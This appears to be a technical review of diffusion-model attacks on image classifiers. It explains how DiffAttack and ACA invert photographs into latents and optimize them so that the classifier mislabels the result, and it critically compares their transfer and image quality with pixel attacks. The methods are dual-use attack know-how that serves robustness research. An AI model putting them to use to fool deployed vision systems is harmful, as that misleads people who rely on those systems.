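# Adversarial images made by optimizing the inverted latents and initial noise of diffusion models

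## How classifiers are attacked and how diffusion models invert an image

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. A typical example for an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, is an altered photograph that any person would still call a dog but the classifier labels as something else. Researchers have known since 2013 that very small changes to the pixels can cause this error. They study it because similar networks process images for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. For years, they produced it mostly by adding faint noise.

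A newer family of attacks uses a diffusion model, a generator such as Stable Diffusion that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise little by little. The attacker inverts a real photograph by running the generator backwards to find the noise, or the partly noised version, that regenerates it. The attacker then changes that noise and runs the generator forwards again to produce a new image that the classifier gets wrong and that is, ideally, close to the photograph. Two of the earliest attacks of this kind, DiffAttack and the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), appeared in 2023. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogs eighteen papers on diffusion attacks against image classifiers and treats inversion followed by a change to the latent as an established method.

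### Access, transfer and pixel bounds

An untargeted attack on a classifier $F$ succeeds when it changes an image $x$ with correct label $y$ into an image $x'$ for which $F(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack is harder because it succeeds only if $F$ assigns $x'$ to one particular wrong class. DiffAttack and ACA are mainly untargeted.

How the attacker searches depends on access. In the white-box setting the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient of its loss, meaning the direction in which each pixel should move to make the correct label less likely. The standard white-box method, projected gradient descent, repeats a single update, given here as Hong, Son and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, write it:

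$$x' = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

$J$ is the loss of a classifier with weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the result back into a permitted region $S$ around the original image.

In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the target's weights and so can't compute its gradients. The attacker can instead query the target many times and use its outputs to guide the attack, or attack a surrogate model, a classifier whose weights are available, and hope that the resulting image also fools the target. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. Most of the diffusion attacks aim for transfer, but an image tuned too closely to the surrogate may not fool any other model.

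The permitted region is normally a ball in an $L_p$ norm. For a change with entries $\delta_i$, the norm is $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_i |\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, and in the limit $p = \infty$ it is the largest absolute change in any entry. An $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 lets each color value change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. Anyone can check whether an attack stays within such a bound, two attacks under the same bound are comparable, and a tight enough bound almost guarantees that people still see the same object.

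Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, the DiffAttack paper, that pixel perturbations can be small by the $L_\infty$ measure and still look like grain laid over the picture. They also argued that this high-frequency noise is a symptom of overfitting to the surrogate, which hurts transfer, and that it is easily removed by purification, a defense that cleans an input before classifying it. An unrelated team, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), argued in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, the ACA paper, that bounded noise does not resemble the difficult images that occur in the real world, and that defenses built against it look stronger than they are because attackers can alter images in other ways.

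An unrestricted adversarial example is an image that a classifier gets wrong though people still see the right class, with no fixed bound on pixel change. Early versions warped shapes, swapped textures or shifted colors. They looked better than pixel noise but did not transfer better to other classifiers. In the DiffAttack paper's comparison, with the convolutional network ResNet-50 as surrogate, the strongest of five pixel attacks lowered the average accuracy of the ten other classifiers to 40.9%. Natural Color Fool, a color-based unrestricted attack, lowered it to 57.8%. PerC-AL, which measures change by perceived color difference, left it at 86.8%, close to the 89.4% that all eleven classifiers averaged on clean images. These results weaken the overfitting argument against pixel noise, at least as an account of the older unrestricted attacks. Diffusion attacks were meant to combine a natural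 look with good transfer.

Dropping the bound also makes it harder to tell whether an attack has met its constraint. The ACA paper states the attacker's problem as maximizing the classifier's loss while keeping the altered image "natural". This constraint has no numerical limit, so evidence is needed to show that an attack satisfies it.

### Latent diffusion

Stable Diffusion works on compressed representations of images instead of pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) use an autoencoder to convert between the two. Its encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, and its decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns a latent back into an image. With a downsampling factor of 8, one of the values they tested, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 28 × 28 grid with a few channels.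 Because the diffusion model operates only on latents, training and sampling take far less computation.

The compression loses detail before any attack begins. *SDXL* (2023), the paper on a later version of Stable Diffusion, measured the autoencoder of the 1.x versions on 256 × 256 photographs and found a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 23.4 decibels between original and reconstruction, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 17 out of 255 color levels. Encoding and decoding a typical photograph therefore breaks an 8/255 pixel bound, so an attack that runs through this autoencoder could hardly stay within one.

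To train the diffusion model, one adds noise to latents in known amounts:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The cumulative signal level $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the timestep $t$ runs from 0 to $T$, which is typically 1,000. Its values form the noise schedule. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ from the noised latent $z_t$ by minimizing the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\|^2$.

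Generation starts from pure noise and goes the other way. Earlier samplers mixed in fresh randomness at every step, so one starting noise could end in very different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, took the fresh randomness out. Their sampler, DDIM, first estimates the clean latent from the predicted noise and then noises that estimate again, to a slightly lower level and with the same prediction:

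$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

DDIM can skip most of the timesteps. Song and colleagues got images in 20 to 100 steps that were about as good as those from 1,000. More important for an attacker, the same starting noise always gives the same image with DDIM. Even when the number of steps changed from 20 to 1,000, images from the same noise shared most high-level features and differed mainly in details, so Song and colleagues regarded the noise as an encoding of the image. An attacker who can find the noise that encodes a given photograph can then edit that noise.

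### Running the sampler backwards

To find it, one reverses the DDIM step. Write $r_t = \sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$ for the ratio of noise to signal at timestep $t$. Solving the step for the noisier latent then gives the inversion formula:

$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}/\bar\alpha_t}\; z_t + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\big(r_{t+1} - r_t\big)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$$

The last factor is an approximation. The denoising step from $t+1$ down to $t$ uses the noise that the network predicts at $z_{t+1}$, so reversing it exactly requires that same prediction. But $z_{t+1}$ is still unknown during inversion, so the prediction at $z_t$ is used instead, on the assumption that the two are close. Hong and colleagues call this assumption linearization.

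A single number in place of the latent makes the consequence visible. Let the signal level fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in one step, let $z = 1$, and let the "network" be the toy rule that the noise is $0.4z$. The two coefficients come to 0.745 and 0.471, so inversion gives

$$0.745 \times 1 + 0.471 \times 0.4 = 0.934.$$

Now denoise. The network receives 0.934 instead of 1 and predicts noise of 0.374 instead of 0.4. The coefficients for the way back are 1.342 and −0.632:

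$$1.342 \times 0.934 - 0.632 \times 0.374 = 1.017.$$

The round trip misses by 0.017, entirely because the prediction changed. With 0.4 in the second line, the answer would be exactly 1.

Smaller steps reduce the error. If the same toy inversion includes an intermediate step at a signal level of 0.7, and denoising does too, the round trip returns 1.008, about half the earlier error. Song and colleagues saw the same tendency on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared reconstruction error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0065 with 20, 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000. They point out that DDIM is in effect Euler's method for a differential equation, which follows a curve in short straight segments, and that inversion follows the same curve in the opposite direction. Using 1,000 steps is impractical for attackers because they have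 to denoise again at every round of their search. DiffAttack samples with 20 steps and ACA with 50.

The errors also build up. Each inversion step starts from the slightly wrong latent produced by the previous step, and each denoising step carries forward the errors of earlier steps. Later researchers have tried to remove the approximation with exact inversion schemes. The attacks of 2023 kept the approximation and corrected for its worst effect, which comes from the text prompt.

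### Prompts, guidance and null-text optimization

A text-to-image model predicts noise from three things: the latent, the timestep and an embedding $C$ of the prompt, a set of vectors that a text encoder computes from the words. Conditioning on the prompt alone tends to be too weak, so users amplify it. The method that nearly everyone uses comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which trained a single network both with the condition and with an empty token in its place. At sampling time the network makes both predictions, and the sampler extrapolates from one through the other:

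$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the embedding of the empty prompt and $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Stable Diffusion uses $w = 7.5$ by default.

Guidance interferes with inversion. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, observed that the accumulated inversion error is negligible for models without a prompt but that a large guidance scale magnifies it. Inverting with guidance on may produce noise that no longer looks Gaussian, which makes edits worse. If the image is instead inverted at $w = 1$ and denoised at $w = 7.5$, the latents drift away from the path they followed during inversion.

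The toy example shows how fast the error grows with guidance. If the prompted prediction stays at $0.4z$ and the empty prompt gives $0.38z$, only 5% less, a guidance scale of 7.5 makes the combined prediction $0.53z$. Denoising from 0.934 then returns 0.940, which raises the error after a single step from 0.017 to 0.060.

Null-text optimization, the remedy of Mokady and colleagues, leaves the network and the prompt alone and adjusts the empty prompt. First they invert at $w = 1$ and record every latent on the way, $z^*_0, \dots, z^*_T$. Then they denoise from $z^*_T$ at full guidance. At each step they tune a separate empty-prompt embedding $\varnothing_t$ by gradient descent, so that the step lands on the recorded latent:

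$$\min_{\varnothing_t} \big\| z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, \varnothing_t, C) \big\|^2$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the latent that the earlier, already tuned steps have reached. In the toy example, shifting the empty-prompt prediction from $0.38z$ to about $0.396z$ is enough to bring the result back to 1. A small correction suffices because guidance multiplies it too.

Mokady and colleagues tested this on 100 captioned photographs. Reconstructions were high quality after 250 iterations, which took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor, and nearly as good as the autoencoder allows after 500 iterations in total. The error beyond the autoencoder's own therefore depends mostly on computing time. Using captions drawn at random from other photographs did not make the reconstructions worse, but a single embedding shared by all timesteps did not converge easily. Both DiffAttack and ACA adopted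 the technique, and image-editing methods still use it. *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (2026) sets out the same objective, and *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the idea to the neutral setting of a style control instead of the empty prompt.

### Attention maps

The prompt enters the network through cross-attention layers, and these leave a readable trace. In such a layer the image features supply a matrix of queries $Q$, and the words of the prompt supply keys $K$ and values $V$. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, define the cross-attention map as

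$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ at image position $i$, and the layer's output is the weighted average $MV$. Plotted as a picture, the column for "bear" lights up where the bear is.

Hertz and colleagues found that these cross-attention maps control an image's layout as well as reflecting it. Using Google's Imagen model, they generated an image of a lemon cake, then changed the prompt to other kinds of cake. When they kept only the starting noise fixed, the new images retained almost none of the original composition. When they also copied in the original cross-attention maps, the composition was preserved. Copying the maps at every denoising step could constrain the new image too much. In one case, they changed a bicycle to a car in the prompt but still got a bicycle,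 because the original maps didn't allow for a car's shape. They also noticed that the early, noisiest denoising steps determine an image's structure.

Self-attention layers use the same formula, but queries, keys and values all come from the image features, so a self-attention map shows how each region relates to every other region. Chen and colleagues, who developed DiffAttack, observed that in Stable Diffusion these maps reflect an image's structure, while cross-attention maps highlight what the words name. An attacker can use the self-attention maps to preserve the layout and the cross-attention maps to shift the model's attention away from the labeled object.

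### The shared attack

With these parts in hand, the basic attack is short.

1. Encode the photograph: $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$.
2. Run $\tau$ inversion steps to reach the noised latent $z_\tau$. The number $\tau$ is the inversion depth.
3. Add a change $\delta$, zero at the start, to get $z_\tau + \delta$.
4. Denoise for $\tau$ steps.
5. Decode the result into an image $x'$.
6. Classify $x'$ with the surrogate model $G$ and compute the loss $J(G(x'), y)$.
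7. Update $\delta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and go back to step 3.

As a single formula, with $\mathrm{Den}_\tau$ for the $\tau$ denoising steps,

$$\max_\delta \; J\big(G(x'), y\big) - \lambda R(x', x), \qquad x' = \mathcal{D}\big(\mathrm{Den}_\tau(z_\tau + \delta)\big)$$

where $R$ is some penalty for straying from the original and $\lambda$ is its weight. DiffAttack penalizes changes in the self-attention maps, and ACA penalizes squared distance from the clean image. DiffAttack goes round the loop 30 times per photograph, ACA 10 times.

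Inversion depth determines how much of the image an attacker can change. Early denoising steps set the layout and late ones fill in detail, so a shallow inversion leaves the composition mostly fixed, which preserves the content but also limits the attack. A deep inversion lets the attacker change everything, including the identity of the object. DiffAttack goes back 5 of its 20 steps, while ACA goes all the way to the initial noise.

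Step 7 takes the most computation because the gradient has to pass back through the decoder and through every denoising step, each of which is a full pass through a large network. In the ACA paper, Chen and colleagues report that storing all the intermediate results for a full denoising run overflows memory, so they approximate the gradient through the denoising steps.

Step 4 may also favor the attacker, as a side effect, because it resembles DiffPure, a well-known purification defense that cleans suspicious inputs by adding noise and then denoising them. Any adversarial change that survives the denoising in the attack's own loop has already passed through something like that defense.

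No step in the loop checks whether a person would still see the right class. ACA caps the size of $\delta$, but a small change to the noise does not guarantee a small change to the pixels, and the penalty $R$ is only a proxy for human judgment.

### Metrics and the standard dataset

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that a classifier gets wrong. Papers differ on whether to include images that it got wrong before the attack, which affects comparisons between them. ACA's figures include them, so clean photographs score 6.83% on average over ten classifiers, from 3.5% for the best to 12.1% for the worst. Inverting and regenerating the photographs without any attack raised the average only to 7.36%, which suggests that reconstruction alone causes few additional errors. An attack that fools a classifier on half of the images it had classified correctly scores 50% if earlier errors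 are excluded and about 53% by ACA's count. DiffAttack's paper instead reports the accuracy that remains after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. One runs both sets through an Inception network, summarizes each set's features by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

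A lower FID means that two sets of images are more alike. DiffAttack measured its images against ImageNet's validation set, where the clean photographs score 57.8, partly because FID runs high on small samples. Attacks should therefore be judged by how far they score above 57.8, not above zero. Pixel attacks made on ResNet-50 scored between 66.0 and 97.9. FID also never compares an attacked image with its own original, so an attack that turned every cat into a convincing dog and every dog into a convincing cat would hardly change the score.

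LPIPS compares two images by feeding both through a pretrained network and adding up the differences between their internal features at several layers, using weights fitted to human judgments of similarity. A lower value means the images are more alike. A high value can indicate that a picture has changed a lot, but a low value does not establish that the labeled object is still recognizable, since a small region may determine the class.

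Nearly all the diffusion attacks are tested on the same 1,000 images, the ImageNet-Compatible dataset. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and standard classifiers learn its 1,000 classes. The DiffAttack paper traces the dataset to the development set of an adversarial-attack competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference. It says the images are 299 × 299 pixels and resizes them to 224 × 224 for Stable Diffusion. The ACA paper instead says the images come from ImageNet's validation set. These accounts conflict, and the word "compatible" fits the first better. A shared test set makes the papers easier to compare, but with only 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, so a lead of one or two points is little evidence that one attack is better than another.

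## Perturbing a lightly noised latent under attention constraints: DiffAttack

DiffAttack runs the shared attack at a shallow inversion depth, a quarter of the way back toward pure noise. Chen and colleagues expected this to work for two reasons. First, a lightly noised latent keeps the photograph's layout but leaves room to alter textures and details. Second, Stable Diffusion has learned what named things look like from a very large number of captioned images, so it can serve as a rough recognizer. An image that fools both it and the surrogate may then fool classifiers the attacker has never seen.

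The team posted its paper on 14 May 2023 and its code two days later, according to the news list of the code repository, *DiffAttack* (2023). The ACA paper followed later that month. Later papers date the two attacks in different orders. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) calls DiffAttack the first method to use diffusion models for adversarial attacks, while Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, cite ACA as a work of 2023 and DiffAttack as a work of 2024. Their dates follow formal publication, since ACA appeared at a conference before DiffAttack appeared in a journal. DiffAttack was released only days before ACA, so the two teams probably worked independently.

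### The attack step by step

The attacker needs a photograph, a surrogate and a caption. The caption is the name of the labeled class, or the surrogate's top prediction if the attacker has no label. The generator is Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a 20-step DDIM sampler, so each step covers about 50 of the 1,000 timesteps.

DiffAttack inverts the encoded photograph for five steps, to roughly timestep 250, with a guidance scale of 0 so that the caption doesn't affect the inversion. It then denoises with a scale of 2.5, a third of Stable Diffusion's default, and uses null-text optimization to keep the reconstruction faithful. Chen and colleagues chose 2.5 because stronger guidance improved transfer but damaged the image. Raising the scale from 1.0 to 2.5 improved transfer a great deal and barely changed FID and LPIPS.

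The attacker then runs the shared loop 30 times. Each round also records the attention maps from the five denoising steps, and a parallel run on an unaltered copy of the inverted latent supplies self-attention maps for comparison. The attacker computes three losses from these maps and the surrogate's output, then updates the latent using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01. AdamW is a form of gradient descent that scales the step separately for each number it adjusts.

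Unlike ACA, DiffAttack sets no explicit limit on the change to the latent, but in practice its optimizer loosely limits it. AdamW rarely changes an entry by much more than the learning rate in one update, so 30 updates can shift each entry by roughly 0.3, compared with a standard deviation of about 1 across the latent's entries. More updates made the attack stronger but reduced image quality.

A modest change to the latent can still change some pixels greatly. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the largest change to any color value is 0.84 of the full range, compared with 0.063 for the pixel attacks shown beside it. They argue that the change is still hard to see because it follows the shapes and textures in the photograph, whereas pixel attacks leave grain.

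### The three losses

In the notation used above, with $x'$ for the decoded image and $G$ for the surrogate, the attacker minimizes

$$L = 10\,L_{\text{attack}} + 10{,}000\,L_{\text{transfer}} + 100\,L_{\text{structure}}.$$

The attack loss is the surrogate's cross-entropy with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -J(G(x'), y)$$

Lowering it makes the correct label less likely. This is the only one of the three losses that involves a classifier.

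The transfer loss is aimed at the diffusion model. Chen and colleagues collect the cross-attention maps between the image and the caption $C$ over all denoising steps, average them into one map $\bar M_C$, and take the variance of its entries:

$$L_{\text{transfer}} = \mathrm{Var}(\bar M_C)$$

An attention map has high variance when it is concentrated on the labeled object and zero variance when it is perfectly even. Minimizing the variance therefore spreads the attention over the whole picture and breaks the link between the word and the object's location. It does not make the diffusion model identify a different object there or lower the total attention that the word receives.

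The structure loss compares the self-attention maps $S_t$ of the altered latent with the maps $S_t^{\text{fix}}$ of the unaltered copy, at every denoising step:

$$L_{\text{structure}} = \big\| S_t - S_t^{\text{fix}} \big\|_2^2$$

This term penalizes the attacker for making two regions of the photograph dissimilar if they resembled each other before the attack, or similar if they did not. It draws on older computer vision work that described an image's structure by how its parts resemble each other and ignored its appearance. Ignoring appearance also weakens the term as a guard on content, because an attacker who recolors a whole object evenly may leave most of these relations unchanged, and nothing else in $L$ compares the new image with the photograph.

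The weights differ so much mainly because the losses have different natural sizes. Suppose the caption's attention is 0.05 over the quarter of the picture that holds the object and 0.01 over the rest. The mean is then 0.02 and the variance 0.0003, which becomes 3 when multiplied by the weight of 10,000. If a surrogate gives the correct class a probability of 74%, its cross-entropy is 0.30, which also becomes 3 when multiplied by its weight of 10. The larger weight is therefore not evidence that fooling the diffusion model matters most. In an ablation with Inception-v3 as surrogate, adding the transfer loss lowered the average accuracy of unseen classifiers by only about one point.

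### Inversion depth

Chen and colleagues base their case for a shallow inversion on a short series of trials, again with Inception-v3. They started with a ten-step inversion without safeguards, reduced it to five steps, and then added the self-attention loss and the null-text reconstruction.

| Inversion steps (of 20) | Self-attention loss | Null-text reconstruction | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
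| 10 | no | no | 97.9 | 0.372 |
| 5 | no | no | 66.7 | 0.142 |
| 5 | yes | no | 63.5 | 0.131 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 62.3 | 0.126 |

The whole series of changes narrows the gap to the clean photographs' FID of 57.8 from 40.1 points to 4.5. Halving the depth does the most to preserve the picture, accounting for 31.2 points of the 35.6-point reduction. The self-attention loss, the more original idea, accounts for 3.2 points, though Chen and colleagues credit it with better texture.

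The number of inversion steps matters only because it affects how far back toward noise the latent goes. In another trial, the team kept five inversion steps and changed the length of the full sampler. With ten steps in total, the images were so poor and so altered in structure that the team left the results out of its plots. Five steps out of ten reach the middle of the noise schedule, as do ten out of twenty, so this result is consistent with the earlier failure at ten out of twenty.

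Keeping the edits shallow weakens the attack. With VGG-19, an older convolutional network, as surrogate, the full DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of ten unseen classifiers to 38.2%. Removing the structure controls lowered it by almost 13 points more, to 25.5%, but preserved the images less well: FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2 and LPIPS from 0.150 to 0.279.

Five inversion steps are also too many for some photographs. The *DiffAttack* repository advises users to shorten the inversion for images that distort too much, and Chen and colleagues write that they do the same. The right number of steps seems to vary by image, and the method has no rule for finding it beyond looking at the result.

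### Changing the prompt instead of the latent

Most diffusion-based image editing works through the prompt, so the obvious alternative to perturbing the latent was to alter the text embedding, and Chen and colleagues tried this. They took the surrogate's two most likely classes, tuned the null-text reconstruction with the name of the first, and then swapped in the name of the second. They adjusted the second name's embedding until the surrogate predicted the second class.

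Changing the embedding worked about as well as changing the latent on the surrogate, Inception-v3, leaving 13.4% accuracy against 13.9%. But the attack hardly transferred to the ten other classifiers, which kept an average accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 65.4% under the latent attack and about 90% on clean photographs. Image quality was somewhat better, with an FID of 58.8 against 62.3. The team's explanation is that an embedding affects the meaning of the whole image and gives little control over local detail.

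That may be right, but the trial changed more than where the perturbation was applied. The text version also pushed the surrogate toward one particular wrong class and dropped the transfer loss. Another of the team's experiments suggests that the push matters. They kept the latent attack but steered it toward the surrogate's runner-up classes, in the hope that a nearby error would be easier to cause. The surrogate's accuracy fell further, from 13.9% to 9.1% with one runner-up and 5.9% with four, but unseen classifiers were more accurate than under the unsteered attack, at 70.4% and 69.1% respectively. Steering alone thus reduced the latent attack's transfer by four or five points, so it could explain perhaps a third of the nearly fifteen-point gap between the text and latent attacks, and the rest still favors perturbing the latent.

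### Changing only the object

A viewer might accept an altered image more readily if its background stayed the same. The cross-attention map offers a free way to find the object. Chen and colleagues divided the averaged map by its maximum and enlarged it to the size of the picture, which gave a mask $M$ with values between 0 and 1. They then gave the classifier a blend of the altered image and the original:

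$$x' \times M + x \times (1 - M)$$

A "hard" mask rounds the values to 0 or 1, so every pixel comes from one image or the other. A "soft" mask keeps the intermediate values.

Masking roughly halved LPIPS, from 0.126 to 0.064 or 0.065, and lowered FID to about 59. In one photograph, it preserved the lettering on a hot-air balloon that the unmasked attack had garbled. But unseen classifiers' accuracy on the adversarial images rose from 65.4% to 74.2% with the simplest hard mask and 76.5% with the soft one. Hard masks also left blocky edges.

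The team infers that classifiers use the background to recognize objects, so an attack that cannot change the background is weaker. But changing an image less also weakens an attack, and the team did not compare masked and unmasked images at equal distortion. Under either explanation, a good part of DiffAttack's transfer comes from changes outside the region that the diffusion model links to the label. The repository offers masking as an option for badly distorted images, but the default attack changes the whole image.

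### Comparison with pixel attacks

In the main experiment, the team used several surrogates to craft attacks on the 1,000 ImageNet-Compatible photographs and measured the average accuracy of the other ten classifiers on the attacked images. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The competing methods included pixel attacks from the FGSM family, which could change each color value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. MI-FGSM adds momentum to the updates, PI-FGSM spreads the noise over patches, and S²I-FGSM averages gradients over copies of the image with altered frequencies. The table compares DiffAttack with the pixel attack that transferred best from the same surrogate.

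| Surrogate | DiffAttack: accuracy left | DiffAttack: FID | Best pixel attack: accuracy left | Best pixel attack: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 38.2% | 63.9 | 49.0% (S²I-FGSM) | 82.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.5% | 62.9 | 49.9% (MI-FGSM) | 76.4 |
| Swin-B | 38.8% | 65.5 | 40.6% (PI-FGSM) | 89.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 62.6 | 40.9% (S²I-FGSM) | 79.8 |
| Mixer-B | 46.8% | 64.2 | 47.3% (PI-FGSM) | 85.5 |
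| ViT-B | 32.2% | 66.4 | 32.4% (S²I-FGSM) | 70.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 22.2% | 73.3 | 20.5% (S²I-FGSM) | 99.4 |
| DeiT-B | 31.2% | 67.6 | 25.7% (S²I-FGSM) | 75.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 65.4% | 62.3 | 58.4% (PI-FGSM) | 92.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that DiffAttack transfers best across a variety of architectures, but their results show a clear lead with only two surrogate models, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2. With five others, the difference is under two points, too small to tell which attack is better from 1,000 images. DiffAttack loses by 5.5 points with DeiT-B and 7 points with Inception-v3. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the losses with Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt, but note that the winning pixel attacks have an FID more than 20 points higher.

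The averages also hide a difference between kinds of target. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM lowered accuracy far more on the other older convolutional networks, leaving VGG-19 at 9.2%, compared with 24.4% under DiffAttack. DiffAttack lowered accuracy more on transformers, leaving ViT-B at 48.8% and DeiT-B at 49.5%, compared with 63.9% and 65.9% under S²I-FGSM. At least with this surrogate, an attacker who knows that the target resembles it would do better with the pixel attack.

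DiffAttack improves appearance more consistently than transfer, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure. Its FID is 4.5 to 15.5 points above the clean score of 57.8, compared with 12 to 42 points above for the pixel attacks in the table. Its LPIPS is usually only a little better than S²I-FGSM's, and it is slightly worse when the images are crafted on Swin-B (0.138 against 0.134). DiffAttack's images therefore look more like photographs than the pixel attacks' images do, but they aren't always much closer to their source photographs. The team relied on these two metrics and on sample pictures. *SCOOTER* (2025) later showed DiffAttack's images to paid human participants.

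Combining several pixel methods produces stronger attacks. Using images crafted on VGG-19, S²I-FGSM with momentum and random resizing left only 26.2% accuracy, 12 points below DiffAttack, but its FID was 104.5. Chen and colleagues argue that a single attack should not have to compete with a combination, and they compare the combination with a version of DiffAttack without its structure controls, which left 25.5% accuracy at an FID of 96.2. They call this version superior, but its 0.7-point lead on transfer is a tie, and at that FID its images have lost most of their natural look.

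Attacks that train a generator once to produce the noise for any photograph did worse on both accuracy and FID. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the best of them left 50.2% accuracy with an FID of 246.7. DiffAttack also benefits from a second surrogate. Without the transfer loss, it left 27.1% accuracy when attacking VGG-19 and ResNet-50 together, compared with 38.0% for S²I-FGSM. With ResNet-50 and ViT-B, both attacks left 24%.

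Pixel attacks nearly always lower the accuracy of the surrogate itself more than DiffAttack does. They usually bring it to zero or close to it, whereas DiffAttack leaves it between 1.8% and 16.6%. DiffAttack also takes about 30 seconds and 14 gigabytes of graphics memory per image, while most of the pixel attacks take less than a second.

### Other kinds of photograph

Chen and colleagues also tested DiffAttack on 1,000 photographs of birds and 1,000 of cars, using classifiers trained to identify bird species and car models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate used to make the adversarial images, DiffAttack transferred best on both sets. With SENet154, another convolutional network, it reduced accuracy on birds only to 52.6%, while PI-FGSM reduced it to 31.8% and Natural Color Fool to 15.5%. On cars, it reduced accuracy to 34.9%, while the best attack reduced it to 24.1%. With SE-ResNet101, DiffAttack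 narrowly led on cars but lost on birds. The team describes the results as strong generalization, though DiffAttack came first in only three of the six comparisons.

They have a good explanation for Natural Color Fool's success on birds. Color distinguishes many species, such as the clay-colored sparrow, so an attack that recolors the bird may change its true class. The classifier's new label is then correct, but the experimenters wrongly count it as a successful attack. The same doubt applies to DiffAttack on these birds, since its structure loss largely ignores color.

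The journal version adds a fourth dataset of aerial images, which look unlike most of what Stable Diffusion was trained on. On 200 of these images, DiffAttack transferred better from all four surrogates than S²I-FGSM, a pixel-based attack and the only one compared. With Swin-B as the surrogate, the other models' accuracy was 47.7% under DiffAttack and 81.0% under S²I-FGSM. With ViT-B, both attacks nearly failed, leaving accuracy at 86.7% and 87.8%. DiffAttack was also less effective against the surrogates themselves, and ResNet-50 still correctly classified 44.5% of the images made to fool it. Unfamiliar images seem to weaken DiffAttack without removing its advantage over S²I-FGSM.

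The journal version otherwise keeps the 2023 preprint's figures for DiffAttack in the main comparison, but it replaces two of the competing attacks, MI-FGSM and PerC-AL, with two color-based ones, ReColorAdv and cAdv. Both transfer worse than DiffAttack from every surrogate in the main table. The change removes two unfavorable comparisons, because MI-FGSM had beaten DiffAttack with Inception-v3 as the surrogate (60.6% against 65.4%) and PerC-AL had a lower FID throughout. This matters little, since PI-FGSM still beats DiffAttack with that surrogate and PerC-AL barely fooled any unseen classifier. The journal version also softens the claim about the diffusion model, calling it an "implicit" surrogate where the preprint called it a "strong" one.

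### Forcing a chosen label

DiffAttack is poor at targeted attacks. To adapt it, Chen and colleagues dropped the transfer loss and rewarded the surrogate's confidence in a chosen wrong class, using the target labels that come with the dataset. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, DiffAttack made the surrogate predict the chosen class for 61.4% of images, compared with 91.4% to 99.7% for the FGSM-type attacks.

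Targeted attacks almost never transferred to the ten other classifiers. DiffAttack produced the chosen class 0.1% of the time, and the best pixel attack, S²I-FGSM, did so 0.6% of the time. Causing any error on an unseen classifier is much easier than causing the same error that the surrogate makes, and perturbing a diffusion latent instead of pixels did not make the same error more likely.

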